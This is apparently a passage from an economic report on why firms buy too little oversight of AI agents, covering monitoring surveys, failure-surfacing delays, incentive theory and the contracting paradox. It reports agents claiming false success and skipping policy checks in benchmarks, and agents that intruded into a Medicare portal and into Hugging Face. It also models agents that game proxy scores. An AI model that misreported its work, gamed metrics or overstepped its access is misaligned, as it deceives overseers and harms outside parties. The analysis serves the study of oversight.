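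The figures for finished apps are even less direct evidence about review. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise there or in the three other marketplaces studied. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them, and Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which. Better code review would help only with poor quality.

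### Signs of the same strain outside software

Scientific publishing faces a similar imbalance. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. He adds that reviewers used to treat clear prose and thorough description as signs of careful research, and that AI has made both signs worthless. If so, AI both increases the number of papers and makes each one harder to judge. An accounts department might have the same trouble if its clerks relied on untidiness to spot careless work. However, Kostakos does not measure reviewers' time.

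Conferences have begun to try AI as a reviewer. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey on a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Of the respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4% agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. These results are opinions and do not show how many errors AI or human reviewers found, or how much time the trial saved.

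Reimers and Waldfogel, cited by Demirer and colleagues, found that new book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. Readers have more to sift through as a result, but the finding does not measure checking, so it does not establish that editors or reviewers were the constraint.

### How much monitoring firms report

New Relic, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,575 IT and engineering leaders and practitioners worldwide for its 2026 Observability Forecast. Observability tools record and display what a computer system is doing. Young says in *Announcing the 2026 Observability Forecast* that New Relic produced the survey with Enterprise Technology Research. The business website Under30CEO gives the figures for monitoring coverage, with separate figures for 278 respondents in financial services.

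| What firms monitor | All respondents | Financial services |
|---|---|---|
| AI applications | 47% | 42% |
| AI agents | 44% | 38% |
| AI agents, expected within a year | 77% | 75% |

In addition, 22% of the financial firms run agents without any monitoring. Under30CEO does not make clear whether the 44% is a share of firms or of agents. If every firm had ten agents and monitored one, coverage would be 100% counted by firm and 10% counted by agent.

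Changes over time are hard to interpret for a similar reason. New Relic reported that use of AI monitoring rose from 42% in 2024 to 54% in 2025. Comparing that with the 47% for AI applications in 2026 would suggest that coverage fell, but the surveys may have asked different questions.

It is also unclear what respondents meant by "monitored". The survey's measures of success concern outages, which respondents across all industries typically found in 41 minutes and fixed in 54. A tool that detects a stalled invoice agent within the hour may not detect one that pays the wrong supplier. The financial firms reported less monitoring of agents than the whole group, yet they had fewer weekly outages and found problems faster, in 35 minutes. The comparison does not show that monitoring is useless, because these firms may have better systems or simpler agents, but it does show that the coverage figure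 alone is a poor measure of how well a firm is protected.

There is less information about spending. Respondents ranked security, governance, risk and compliance as their main reason for investing in observability, ahead of AI applications. The ranking doesn't include how much they spend on observability, so it can't be compared with their spending on agents.

Vendors run many of these surveys, including the Cisco survey described earlier. Grafana Labs (2026) collected 1,363 responses to its observability survey through online outreach and industry events. Dynatrace's *The Pulse of Agentic AI 2026* draws on 919 senior leaders at large companies. Both companies sell monitoring tools. For a report on AI-written code, New Relic commissioned a survey of 200 US managers and executives with authority to buy software, who are its potential customers.

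That report finds that AI-written code looks better in review but does worse in use, a claim the next section examines. New Relic's *2026 AI Code Report* (2026) calls the gap "the strategic opening for the observability category in 2026". A monitoring vendor benefits from finding that firms monitor too little, which may influence the questions it asks and the results it promotes. The choice of respondents could bias the results in the other direction, because people who attend monitoring events probably work at firms that monitor more than most. The net bias is unknown, so the coverage figures are best treated as rough.

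### When low coverage makes sense

Even with an accurate coverage figure, we could not conclude that firms buy too little oversight, because some work is not worth checking. The invented firm spends $30,000 a month checking 10% of its invoices, which prevents $96,000 of losses. Checking the other 90,000 would cost $270,000 and prevent only $64,000 of losses. That extra checking would pay for itself only if each error cost about $1,700 instead of $400.

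Suppose a competitor with the same invoices checks half of them at random. It spends $150,000 a month to prevent $80,000 of losses. A survey would show it with five times the first firm's coverage, but it loses $70,000 a month by checking, while the first firm gains $66,000. Similarly, a bank might reasonably leave an agent that drafts social media posts unmonitored while closely monitoring one that approves refunds.

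Low coverage is a sign of under-investment only if checking some of the unmonitored work would save more than it costs, counting losses to suppliers and customers as well as to the firm. The respondents' plans are weak evidence that it would. They expect to raise their coverage of agents from 44% to 77% within a year, which they would have little reason to do if they thought the remaining work was not worth monitoring. But reporting a plan doesn't commit them to it, and some of the gap may be the ordinary delay between deploying a new system and setting up controls for it.

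A survey could separate these explanations by asking what the unmonitored agents do, how often they fail and what each failure costs. Many firms would be unable to answer, because a firm that deployed an agent last year may not yet know about most of the agent's errors.

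## How long do agent failures take to surface?

The 18 months that the invented firm's errors take to surface, on average, is an assumption. The evidence about real agents is indirect. Benchmarks show how often agents fail without any sign, studies of AI-written code count the defects that developers fix in the following months, and a few incidents have public dates.

### Why some failures stay hidden

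A failure surfaces quickly if it stops something that someone is waiting for. If an agent that books invoices crashes, the queue grows and a clerk notices the same morning. But if the agent reports that it has booked an invoice when it hasn't, the queue shrinks as usual, and the first person to notice may be the supplier who wasn't paid.

Other failures do no harm until rare conditions arise. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a line of code that Devin, an autonomous coding agent, added to a project in December 2024. The line requests data from another service without limiting how long it waits. It works as long as the service responds, but may hang indefinitely if the service doesn't. The line was still in the latest version the researchers examined.

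A small bias may be invisible when each decision looks reasonable on its own. Suppose the firm's agent also settles disputes over quantities, and favours the supplier in 52% of them when it should do so in half. The firm would need about 2,500 disputes to distinguish the excess from chance at two standard errors, a common threshold. At 100 disputes a month, that takes 25 months.

The harm may also be an externality. An underpaid supplier knows that something is wrong but can't see the agent's log, and the firm that has the log has little reason to check it.

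### False success in two benchmarks

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often false success occurs by comparing the agent's claim of completion with the state of the system it worked on. For example, an airline agent tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund, but the database contains no refund.

The main data come from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service in which a program compares the final state of the system with the correct one. Advani collected 9,876 runs by models from eight families. The agents failed in 1,730 runs and claimed success in 616 of those, or 36%. In another 44% of the failures they admitted they could not do the task, and the rest were ambiguous. The last column below gives the results as a share of all runs, which is closer to what a deployer would experience.

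| Type of customer service | Failed runs | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 of 1,797 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 895 of 4,029 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 442 of 4,050 | 3% | 0.4% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check independently whether the agent's action worked. This may explain why false success is so rare there, but Advani treats it only as a hypothesis because the evidence comes from one type of task and 15 false successes. The false success rate also ranged across models from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model generates long reasoning before it answers, but that reasoning often contained arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

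Advani sorted the closing messages by their wording, and human labels agreed with this sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200. A second benchmark, AppWorld, avoids the problem of wording because its agents record either "success" or "fail" in a database. Among 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agents had reported success in 75.8%. This figure is a poor guide to current agents, since the models date from the time of GPT-4o and Advani kept only the two agent designs that sometimes reported failure. (The other two always reported success when they finished.)

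False success made up 88% of these failures on the easiest AppWorld tasks and 70% on the hardest. A firm that reviews only difficult work might therefore miss many false successes, although agents presumably fail less often on easy tasks.

Even a check of the final result can miss a failure. Cao and colleagues, whom Advani cites, found that in 27–78% of the apparent successes on an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark, the agent breached procedure, such as by skipping a required policy check. An invoice agent might pay the right supplier the right amount without the approval that the firm's rules require. The books would be correct, so only someone who read the agent's steps would find the breach.

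These benchmarks show how many failures occur without a warning, but not how long the failures would go unnoticed, because the scoring program finds them at once. A deployer usually has no such program, and AI models that Advani used to judge the transcripts were bad at spotting false success.

### AI-written code in the months after approval

Software allows a longer follow-up, because a project's history shows when developers fixed or removed each line. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked the lines added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Developers and agents changed or removed agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones. But within 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of the agent-written lines, compared with 2.7% of the human-written ones. People made more than half of these fixes to the agents' code.

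In projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review, agent-written lines needed changing more often relative to human-written lines. This relative rate was about 6% higher for every extra 10 percentage points of unreviewed pull requests. The pattern is consistent with review catching defects early, but projects that review less may also differ in other ways.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted reverts and found a more reassuring result. Developers reverted 11.5% of human pull requests within 90 days, 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those from Devin. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. Kraishan concludes that the feared build-up of poor code had not appeared within 90 days. But developers choose which tasks to give each agent, so Codex may have had easier work.

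Part of the disagreement comes from method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed the same 854,139 lines of code in 88 ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, tended to stay unchanged for longer than human code, and almost no method reversed this. Devin's code needed changes sooner in 15 of 22 analyses across projects when every line counted as independent evidence, but in only 3 when the analysis allowed for lines in the same project changing together. When Rahman and colleagues reran Xia and Miller's design, the result on bug fixes depended on how they identified bug fixes. The gap between 4.0% and 2.7% is therefore tentative.

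Survival is an ambiguous measure for slow failures, because code that nobody changes may be sound or may contain a defect that nobody has found. The follow-up is also short. If defects took 18 months on average to surface, with the same chance of surfacing in every month, 15% would surface during a 90-day study and 28% during a 180-day study. The comparison between agents and people would still be fair if their defects surfaced at the same speed. If the agents' defects surfaced more slowly, the comparison would make the agents look better than they are.

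Some of the damage may never appear as a bug. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The adopters wrote far more code at first, but the difference disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis tools, which look for likely defects without running the code, rose by 30% and code complexity rose by 42%, and both increases persisted.

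Much of this happened because the projects had grown. After adjusting for size, the Cursor study found no significant effect on warnings and an increase of about 9% in complexity. Warnings are also not failures in themselves. But the study found that more complex code reduced how much code developers added later, so poor code may slow a team down without the team ever tracing the problem to the agent. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, so the results may not hold for newer agents.

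### Occurrence, discovery and disclosure

Three incidents from 2026 have dates that help distinguish when the failure happened, when it was discovered and when it was disclosed. The Medicare dates are in Australian time.

| Incident | Did it arise in a test? | Occurred | Discovered | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta agent exposes user and company data | No, internal use | March | After two hours | Public by July |
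| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Yes | 19 June | By 12 August, by OpenAI | To the agency on 10 September, to the public on 24 September |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | 11–13 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | To the public on 16 July |

Srikumar and Nguyen use the Meta case to show the need for real-time monitoring. The case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took much longer to surface. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending, and the agent gained access to non-public files on the portal. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

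OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of past test and training runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff read it about 36 hours later. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* puts the total delay before the email at 84 days, counting from 18 June, the date of the incident in US time.

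The agency had not detected the intrusion. The prime minister said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The incident surfaced because OpenAI had kept records of its agents' runs and later reviewed them, and it might still be unknown without that review.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, noticed the attack on it before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its technical report of August 2026. An outsider can therefore help failures surface sooner, but only if it watches its own systems closely. A small supplier would be in a weaker position than Hugging Face or the Australian government.

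Disclosure adds a further delay. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six reports. Tom's Hardware points out that the Medicare case was apparently not among them. The framework puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. This may be justified in each case, but it leaves the public record with fewer of the failures that matter most to outsiders.

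All three incidents involved large AI developers, and none arose in a customer's use of an agent, so they are weak evidence of how long an ordinary deployer would take to notice a wrong payment. A list of known incidents also omits failures that are still hidden, so its average delay will tend to be too short.

### Why a young deployment looks safer than it is

The same omission affects a firm's own records, and it is worse if the firm's use of agents is growing. Suppose use grows at a constant rate g, failures are a constant share of the work, and each hidden failure has a constant chance of surfacing, at a rate of λ per year. The average time to surface is then 1 ÷ λ years.

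Take the current number of failures per year as 1. The number per year was e^(−g × a) at a time a years ago, and adding up the whole past gives 1 ÷ g failures. Of the failures that are a years old, a share e^(−λ × a) is still hidden. Adding those up gives 1 ÷ (g + λ) hidden failures. The hidden share is therefore g ÷ (g + λ), and the rest have surfaced:

visible share = λ ÷ (λ + g)

If use doubles every six months, g is 0.693 ÷ 0.5, or about 1.39 a year. If failures take 18 months on average to surface, λ is 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67 a year. The visible share is then 32%.

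Suppose the invented firm reached its 100,000 invoices a month by doubling its volume every six months. Its agent would have made about 4,300 errors so far, and the firm would know of about 1,400. Dividing the known errors by all the invoices processed gives an error rate of 0.16%, but the true rate is 0.5%. The table shows the share of errors the firm would know about at other rates of growth.

| Average time to surface | Use doubles every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
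|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 81% | 90% | 95% |
| 6 months | 42% | 59% | 74% |
| 18 months | 19% | 32% | 49% |

The formula assumes that growth has gone on for a long time. A firm that started recently has a less complete record of its errors. If errors take 18 months on average to surface, a firm that began a year ago and has processed the same number of invoices every month would know of only 27% of its errors.

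The formula also assumes that the agent doesn't improve and that every failure eventually surfaces. The visible share depends on how fast failures grow, so if the error rate halves every year while use doubles every six months, failures double only once a year and the visible share rises to 49%. If some failures never surface, the true visible share is lower.

The most doubtful assumption is that an error's chance of surfacing is constant. If every error took exactly 18 months to surface, the firm would know only about errors made at least 18 months ago, when its volume was at most an eighth of today's, and the visible share would be 12.5%. That is the lowest possible share for this growth rate and an average delay of 18 months, because any variation in the delay raises it.

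Evidence from code suggests a lot of variation. Xia and Miller found that bug fixes came fastest in the first few weeks. Liu and colleagues used static analysis to find likely defects in 302,600 changes by AI coding tools, then checked which were still in the latest version of each project. About 21% of the issues under three months old remained, as did 23% of those over nine months old. If all the issues had the same constant chance of disappearing, hardly any would have lasted nine months. It seems that developers remove many issues within weeks and leave others for a long time. (An issue can also disappear because someone rewrites the file without noticing it, so this is only a rough guide to time to surface.)

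With such a mixture, a firm's records can also understate how common slow errors are. Suppose three-quarters of the invoice agent's errors surface after one month on average and the rest after 69 months, which still gives an overall average of 18 months. If use doubled every six months, the firm would know of 70% of its errors overall, including 90% of the quick ones but only 11% of the slow ones. It might then conclude that slow errors were rare.

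The firm can partly correct for this by grouping known errors by the month the agent made them instead of the month someone found them. The oldest months then have the most complete counts, but their errors may come from an agent the firm no longer uses.

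## Why would a firm buy too little oversight when failures surface late?

A firm buys too little oversight if it skips checks that would save more than they cost, counting everyone's losses. But whoever decides on a check tends to count only the losses that she expects to bear herself. Her private rule is to order the check if:

cost of the check < error rate × detection rate × loss she expects to bear

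When failures surface late, she expects to bear less of the loss, even though the harm is as large as before.

### The private value of one check

At the invented firm, the agent gets 3% of high-risk invoices wrong. A clerk's $3 check catches 80% of these errors, and an uncaught error costs $400, so each check avoids $9.60 in losses on average. If the loss comes 18 months later and the firm discounts the future at 10% a year, that saving is worth $8.32 today.

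Suppose the finance manager who sets the checking budget has a 60% chance of still being accountable when the error surfaces, as she would if about 29% of such managers left the job each year. The check is then worth $4.99 to her. If half of the loss also falls on suppliers and other outsiders, the check is worth $2.50, and she doesn't order it.

| Who decides | Value if errors surface at once | Value if errors surface after 18 months |
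|---|---|---|
| Owner who bears the whole loss | $9.60 | $8.32 |
| Owner who bears half the loss | $4.80 | $4.16 |
| Manager, when the firm bears the whole loss | $9.60 | $4.99 |
| Manager, when the firm bears half the loss | $4.80 | $2.50 |

If the error surfaced at once, the manager would value the check at $4.80 and order it, even with outsiders bearing half the loss. With the delay, the manager's short tenure and the loss to outsiders are together enough to stop the check, though neither would be alone. Discounting matters least, since an owner who bore the whole loss would drop the check only if she discounted the future at more than 117% a year.

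Dropping the checks on all 10,000 high-risk invoices saves $30,000 a month and causes future losses with a present value of $83,200. Catalini and colleagues call deploying agents without verifying their work "privately rational" in this sense.

The result is close, however, and it assumes that every error takes exactly 18 months to surface. If errors instead have a constant chance of surfacing each month, with the same average delay, some surface while the manager is still there, and the check is worth $2.90 to her. The rule can also lead to too much checking. A manager who expected each wrong payment to cost her the equivalent of $1,700, perhaps because she feared for her job, would want to check even the ordinary invoices.

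### Why shareholders may not correct a short-sighted manager

Economists call it managerial myopia when a manager neglects later benefits to improve current results. Cutting valuable checks makes a company worth less, which gives shareholders a reason to punish it. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) shows why shareholders may still fail to prevent it, even if investors are fully rational and the manager has no plans to leave.

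In Stein's model, investors see a company's earnings but not everything that produced them. Managers can raise this year's earnings by cutting spending that would have paid off next year. Investors use current earnings to forecast future ones, so managers who care about today's share price have a reason to inflate current earnings. Investors expect this and mark the earnings down by the right amount. But if a manager stopped inflating her earnings, investors would still mark them down, and her company would look worse than it was. Stein compares her position to the prisoner's dilemma.

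The result is that managers reject any hidden investment that returns less than a certain hurdle rate:

1 + hurdle rate = (1 + r) ÷ (1 − π) × (1 + π × α ÷ r)

Here r is the return that shareholders require, and π is the weight the manager puts on today's share price. That weight could be the fraction of her shares she is about to sell, or the chance that a takeover will force her to sell them all. α is how much an extra dollar of earnings today raises investors' forecast of earnings in each future year. If π is zero, the hurdle rate is r. If r is 10%, π is 10% and α is one half, the hurdle rate is 83%.

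For a firm that bears half the loss, a $3 check saves $4.80 after 18 months, a return of about 37% a year. That is far more than shareholders require, but a manager with an 83% hurdle would reject it. (The comparison is loose, because investments in Stein's model pay off after one period.)

Oversight fits the model's main assumption well. Investors can see a new factory, but they can't easily distinguish spending on reading an agent's drafts from other operating costs. Stein gives the similar example of extra staff time spent looking after clients. The model also predicts less myopia at start-ups, because investors can learn little about their future from current earnings. An established company may therefore be more tempted than a young one to cut checks that investors can't see.

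The opposing view, which Stein attributes to the economist Michael Jensen, is that shareholder pressure stops managers from spending money on projects that serve their own interests. Some checking might be wasteful in this way, for instance if it mainly protects a department's headcount. Stein accepts that market pressure has benefits as well as costs, but objects to the assumption that it removes only wasteful spending.

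Most managers of accounts departments have little influence on the share price. For them, a bonus based on this year's costs has a similar effect.

### Rewards for what the firm can count

Such a bonus rewards one part of the job because the firm can measure it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs that combine tasks that are easy to measure with others that are hard to measure. Its opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

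In the model, an employee divides her effort between tasks, and her pay depends on imperfect measures of the results. The firm looks for the contract that maximises:

value of the work − cost of the effort − ½ × risk aversion × variance of pay

The last term reflects the risk an employee takes on when her pay depends on noisy measures, for which the firm has to compensate her. Rewarding a task that the firm measures badly is therefore expensive. But if the firm rewards only the tasks it measures well, and all the tasks compete for the same attention, she will neglect the others. The best bonus for one task thus depends on how well the firm can measure the rest. A fixed wage with no bonus may be best, even when the firm can measure some of the work well and the employee would respond to a bonus for it.

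Suppose a clerk needs four minutes to check an invoice properly and one minute to glance at it. If the firm paid her for each invoice she approved, she could earn four times as much by glancing. If errors surfaced the next day, the firm could dock her pay for them. When they take 18 months to surface, the firm has to pay her before it knows how well she checked. The finance manager has the same incentive to skimp on checking if her bonus depends on the number of invoices processed and the size of her budget.

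The software company also set a target for something it could count when it told its engineers to double their merged pull requests. The share of pull requests that received a written human comment then fell. The theory would predict this, but the increase in code might have had the same effect without any target.

Fixed pay is one remedy, if people will work carefully without a bonus. Another is to separate the jobs: Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a firm should give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to someone else, with one person responsible for each task. The accounts department could reward one team for volume and pay a separate team a fixed salary to check the results. Many organisations have not yet made anyone clearly responsible for monitoring AI, according to Cisco's survey.

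### When the firm misjudges its own error rate

So far the decision-maker has known how often the agent fails. But as the previous section showed, a firm whose use of agents is growing fast may know of only about a third of their errors. If the agent got 3% of the high-risk invoices wrong, the firm would see an error rate of about 1% in its records and value a check at only $2.70 after discounting. Even an owner who bore the whole loss and planned to stay forever would turn the check down.

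This mistake can sustain itself, because a firm that does not check has to wait for errors to surface on their own. The firm can correct it by checking a sample. If a clerk checked 500 of the high-risk invoices, at a cost of $1,500, she would find about 12 errors, when the firm would expect about 4 from its records. An owner who knows that her records are incomplete may instead overestimate the hidden errors and check too much.

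### When customers can't see the checks

Customers might pay more for careful work, but only if they can recognise it. Suppose a bookkeeping company runs the agent for its clients, who bear the losses from its errors. A client would pay up to $8.32 for a check on a high-risk invoice if she knew it was done. If she can't tell, and believes that half of all bookkeepers check, she will pay any of them at most $4.16 extra. A bookkeeper who skips the check still collects the $4.16 and saves the $3 the check costs.

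As more bookkeepers do this, clients lower their estimates and pay less. Once the extra payment falls below $3, even a careful bookkeeper loses money on each check. Bookkeepers then stop checking, although each check would have been worth $5.32 more than it cost. Economists call this a lemons problem, after George Akerlof's account of the market for used cars. Clients would soon learn which bookkeepers were careful if errors surfaced at once, but with an 18-month delay a careless one can keep its clients for a long time.

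### Pinter's model of owners who buy verification

All these causes point towards too little oversight, but *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) gives a reason why owners might buy too much. It models a whole economy in which wages respond to what firms and their agents do.

Each firm in the model owns some AI capacity, and its agent divides this between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises a proxy score. The proxy score measures an apparent achievement that the owner doesn't value in itself, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. An invoice agent might improve its completion rate by closing invoices that it had not matched to a supplier. If b is the capacity the agent diverts in this way, it chooses b to maximise:

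expected share of profit kept × profit from useful work + ψ × log(1 + b ÷ b₀)

The agent puts weight ψ on the proxy score, and b₀ determines how quickly the appeal of further diversion declines. The owner knows the agent's objective but can't control how it uses the capacity.

Diversion by one firm's agent also endangers other firms. If X is total diversion across the economy and ξ measures how dangerous diversion is, a common loss occurs with probability 1 − e^(−ξX) and destroys part of everyone's output. Pinter gives the attack on Hugging Face as an example of an agent harming an outside organisation, and adds that a fault at one firm could spread through shared systems. Each owner accounts for the common loss but treats its probability as given, because her own agent hardly changes it.

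Falling wages limit diversion to some extent. When agents divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI for their employees to work with, so they want fewer employees and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful work more profitable. The agents care about profit too, so they divert less than they would at a fixed wage.

Common risk has the opposite effect, because it threatens the firm's profit but not the agent's proxy score. If this effect is strong enough, the same economy can settle at either low or high diversion, about 3% or 87% of capacity in one of Pinter's illustrations.

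### Why owners might buy too much

In an extension of the model, owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make the proxy score harder to earn. Verification of intensity s multiplies ψ by e^(−s), and its cost rises with the square of s.

When one owner verifies more, her agent does more useful work, and she values the gain at the current wage. If all owners verify more, useful production expands, firms compete for the same workers, and wages rise. Useful work becomes less profitable, so the agents resume some of their diversion. The higher wages only transfer income from owners to workers, but the owners have paid for a larger reduction in diversion than they get. Without common risk, people would therefore be better off if all firms cut their verification slightly.

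With common risk, each owner's verification also protects every other firm a little, a benefit she ignores. Whether owners buy too little depends on which effect is larger. In Pinter's numerical example, the common loss has a probability of about 4.3% and would halve everyone's income. With these numbers, Pinter's formulas imply that owners buy too little verification for the capacity they have. If diversion were less dangerous and the probability were below about 1%, the formulas would imply that owners buy too much verification for their capacity.

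### Why a shift from capacity to verification helps

Pinter gets a more definite result when owners can change capacity and verification together. At an owner's private optimum, the last dollar she spends on capacity earns her as much as the last dollar on verification, so she loses almost nothing by moving a small amount from one to the other.

Suppose all owners cut AI capacity at the same time and spend the savings on verification. Their agents divert less of the remaining capacity, so the amount of useful work stays the same. Production does not expand, so wages do not rise and nothing offsets the fall in diversion. The common loss becomes less likely, and people are better off. In the numerical example, cutting capacity by about 4.5% would reduce diversion by about 12% and lower the probability of the common loss from 4.3% to 3.8%.

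No owner has a reason to do this alone, because nearly all the benefit goes to others. Firms may therefore buy the right amount of verification for the agents they run and still run too many agents. A subsidy for verification might not fix this. Pinter notes that it would generally change spending differently than the coordinated shift would.

The model applies only partly to slow failures, because nobody in it leaves before the loss occurs and no failure stays hidden. It also excludes honest mistakes, because an unsuccessful attempt at useful work does not count as diversion. It therefore covers an agent that reports false successes to improve its score, but not one that confuses two suppliers with similar names. The wage effect also depends on a fixed supply of labour. If firms could draw workers from elsewhere, wages would rise less, and owners would be more likely to buy too little verification.

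The size of the effects in practice is also unknown. Pinter asked four AI models for plausible values in a hypothetical economy of 10,000 software firms, and collected three answers from each. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity and that the common loss has a yearly probability of 0.1% to 1.3%. Two of the more adverse scenarios imply probabilities of about 68% and 83%. These figures are based on the AI models' answers, not on measurements. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory and suggests estimating the economic model from data on real agents.

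### Reputation

A firm that loses business when its errors come to light bears more of the harm it causes. In the worked example, the manager would order the check if each error cost the firm at least $240. The firm already bears $200, so another $40 of lost business per error would be enough. If errors surfaced at once, the threshold would be $125. The delay nearly doubles the threshold, but the amount is still small.

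Reputation gives a firm a reason to buy oversight only if outsiders can connect the harm to its cause. An underpaid supplier has to notice the shortfall, blame the firm's poor oversight, and then either raise its prices or warn others, which is less likely 18 months later. Owners also bear most of the damage to the firm's name, and a manager who has left may escape it.

### Pay that waits for the errors

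Employment contracts can deal with short tenure more directly. Suppose the firm holds back part of the manager's pay and reduces it if errors surface, even after she has left. If the deduction matched the firm's own loss, a check would be worth $4.16 to her, as it is to an owner who bears half the loss, so she would order it, but she would still ignore losses to outsiders.

*Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2015) analyses such contracts for bankers. In the model, a banker must win business, which the bank sees at once, and choose or manage it diligently, which shows only over time. Without diligence, a bad event such as a loan default is likely to occur sooner, and part of the harm falls on customers or society.

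Delaying the bonus gives the bank more information but costs more, because the banker is more impatient than the bank. Suppose the invented firm discounts the future at 10% a year and its manager at 20%. If the firm delays her bonus by 18 months, it has to pay about 14% more in today's money to keep her equally satisfied, and 63% of the errors from the month she earned it will have surfaced by then. A three-year delay raises these figures to 30% and 86%. The shares of errors assume that a hidden error has the same chance of surfacing every month. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) extends this trade-off to more general kinds of information.

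A law that forces firms to delay bonuses may not increase diligence. If a bank would otherwise pay bonuses only for winning business, a mandatory delay leads it to tie them to later results as well, and diligence increases. But if the bank already rewards diligence, a longer delay may only make those rewards more expensive, and the bank may then encourage less diligence. Hoffmann and colleagues find that this second outcome is more likely when the bank bears most of the risk itself or has separated the job of winning business from that of managing risk. An accounts department that had followed Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate the jobs might therefore gain little from such a law.

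Banks show that deferred pay is practical. A European directive that took effect in 2011 set strict rules for bankers' bonuses, and Austria went as far as requiring five-year delays. But the 2015 paper is theoretical and does not measure whether the rules made bankers more careful.

Firms can also put penalties into their contracts with suppliers and customers, so that less of the loss falls on outsiders. These penalties are weaker if the firm can't pay them or if the deadline for claims passes before the error surfaces.

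### How much of this has been tested on deployers

The causes described here come mostly from theory, much of it older than AI agents. The best-supported claim is that outsiders bear some of the losses. For example, Hugging Face and the Australian government had to deal with intrusions by agents that OpenAI supervised. But those incidents don't show how much of the loss from an ordinary deployment falls on outsiders, or whether deployers check less because of it.

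The other links have weaker support. The fall in commented reviews at the software company is consistent with multitask theory but may have another explanation. The claim that firms underestimate their error rates rests on arithmetic and on the assumption that they take their records at face value. Nobody appears to have tested whether deployers check less when their managers change jobs often, or whether customers who can see a firm's oversight pay more for it. There also seem to be no field tests of deferred pay or reputation among firms that use agents.

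Stein warned that myopia is difficult to test directly, because managers are most likely to cut spending that the accounts do not show. Firms that deploy AI agents may be easier to study than the companies he had in mind, because their software can record how carefully people check the agents' work. An invoice system, for example, can log who opened each draft and how long they took to approve it. A researcher with those records could see whether checking declines as a bonus date approaches, or in the months before a manager leaves.

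## Why do people check less well as agents get better?

A firm can pay someone to check an agent's work without getting a real check, because the reviewer decides how closely to read and the firm often sees only that she approved it. As the agent improves, there are fewer errors for her to find, so her results depend less on whether she read the work at all.

### The contracting paradox

Suppose the invented firm pays its clerk only for results, and a careful check costs her $3 in time and effort. The agent gets 0.5% of invoices wrong, and a careful check catches 80% of errors. Checking therefore raises the chance that an invoice ends up correct from 99.5% to 99.9%. If the clerk earns a bonus for every correct invoice, careful checking pays her only if:

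0.5% × 80% × bonus ≥ $3

The bonus has to be at least $750 an invoice. A clerk who approved everything unread would still collect it 99.5% of the time.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described this problem in 2025 and called it the human-AI contracting paradox. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high", especially as AI improves. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, a rational firm might respond by delaying adoption of the AI, letting the AI work alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people alert, even if a person and an AI together would do the best work.

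The paradox can lead a firm to forgo a check that is clearly worth having. Among the high-risk invoices, where the agent gets 3% wrong, the necessary bonus falls to $125, but the check prevents only $9.60 of losses, so the firm would not pay the bonus. Among the other 90,000 invoices, the bonus would have to be almost $1,700. Attention costs less where errors are concentrated, which is why Bastani and Cachon see an advantage in AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others.

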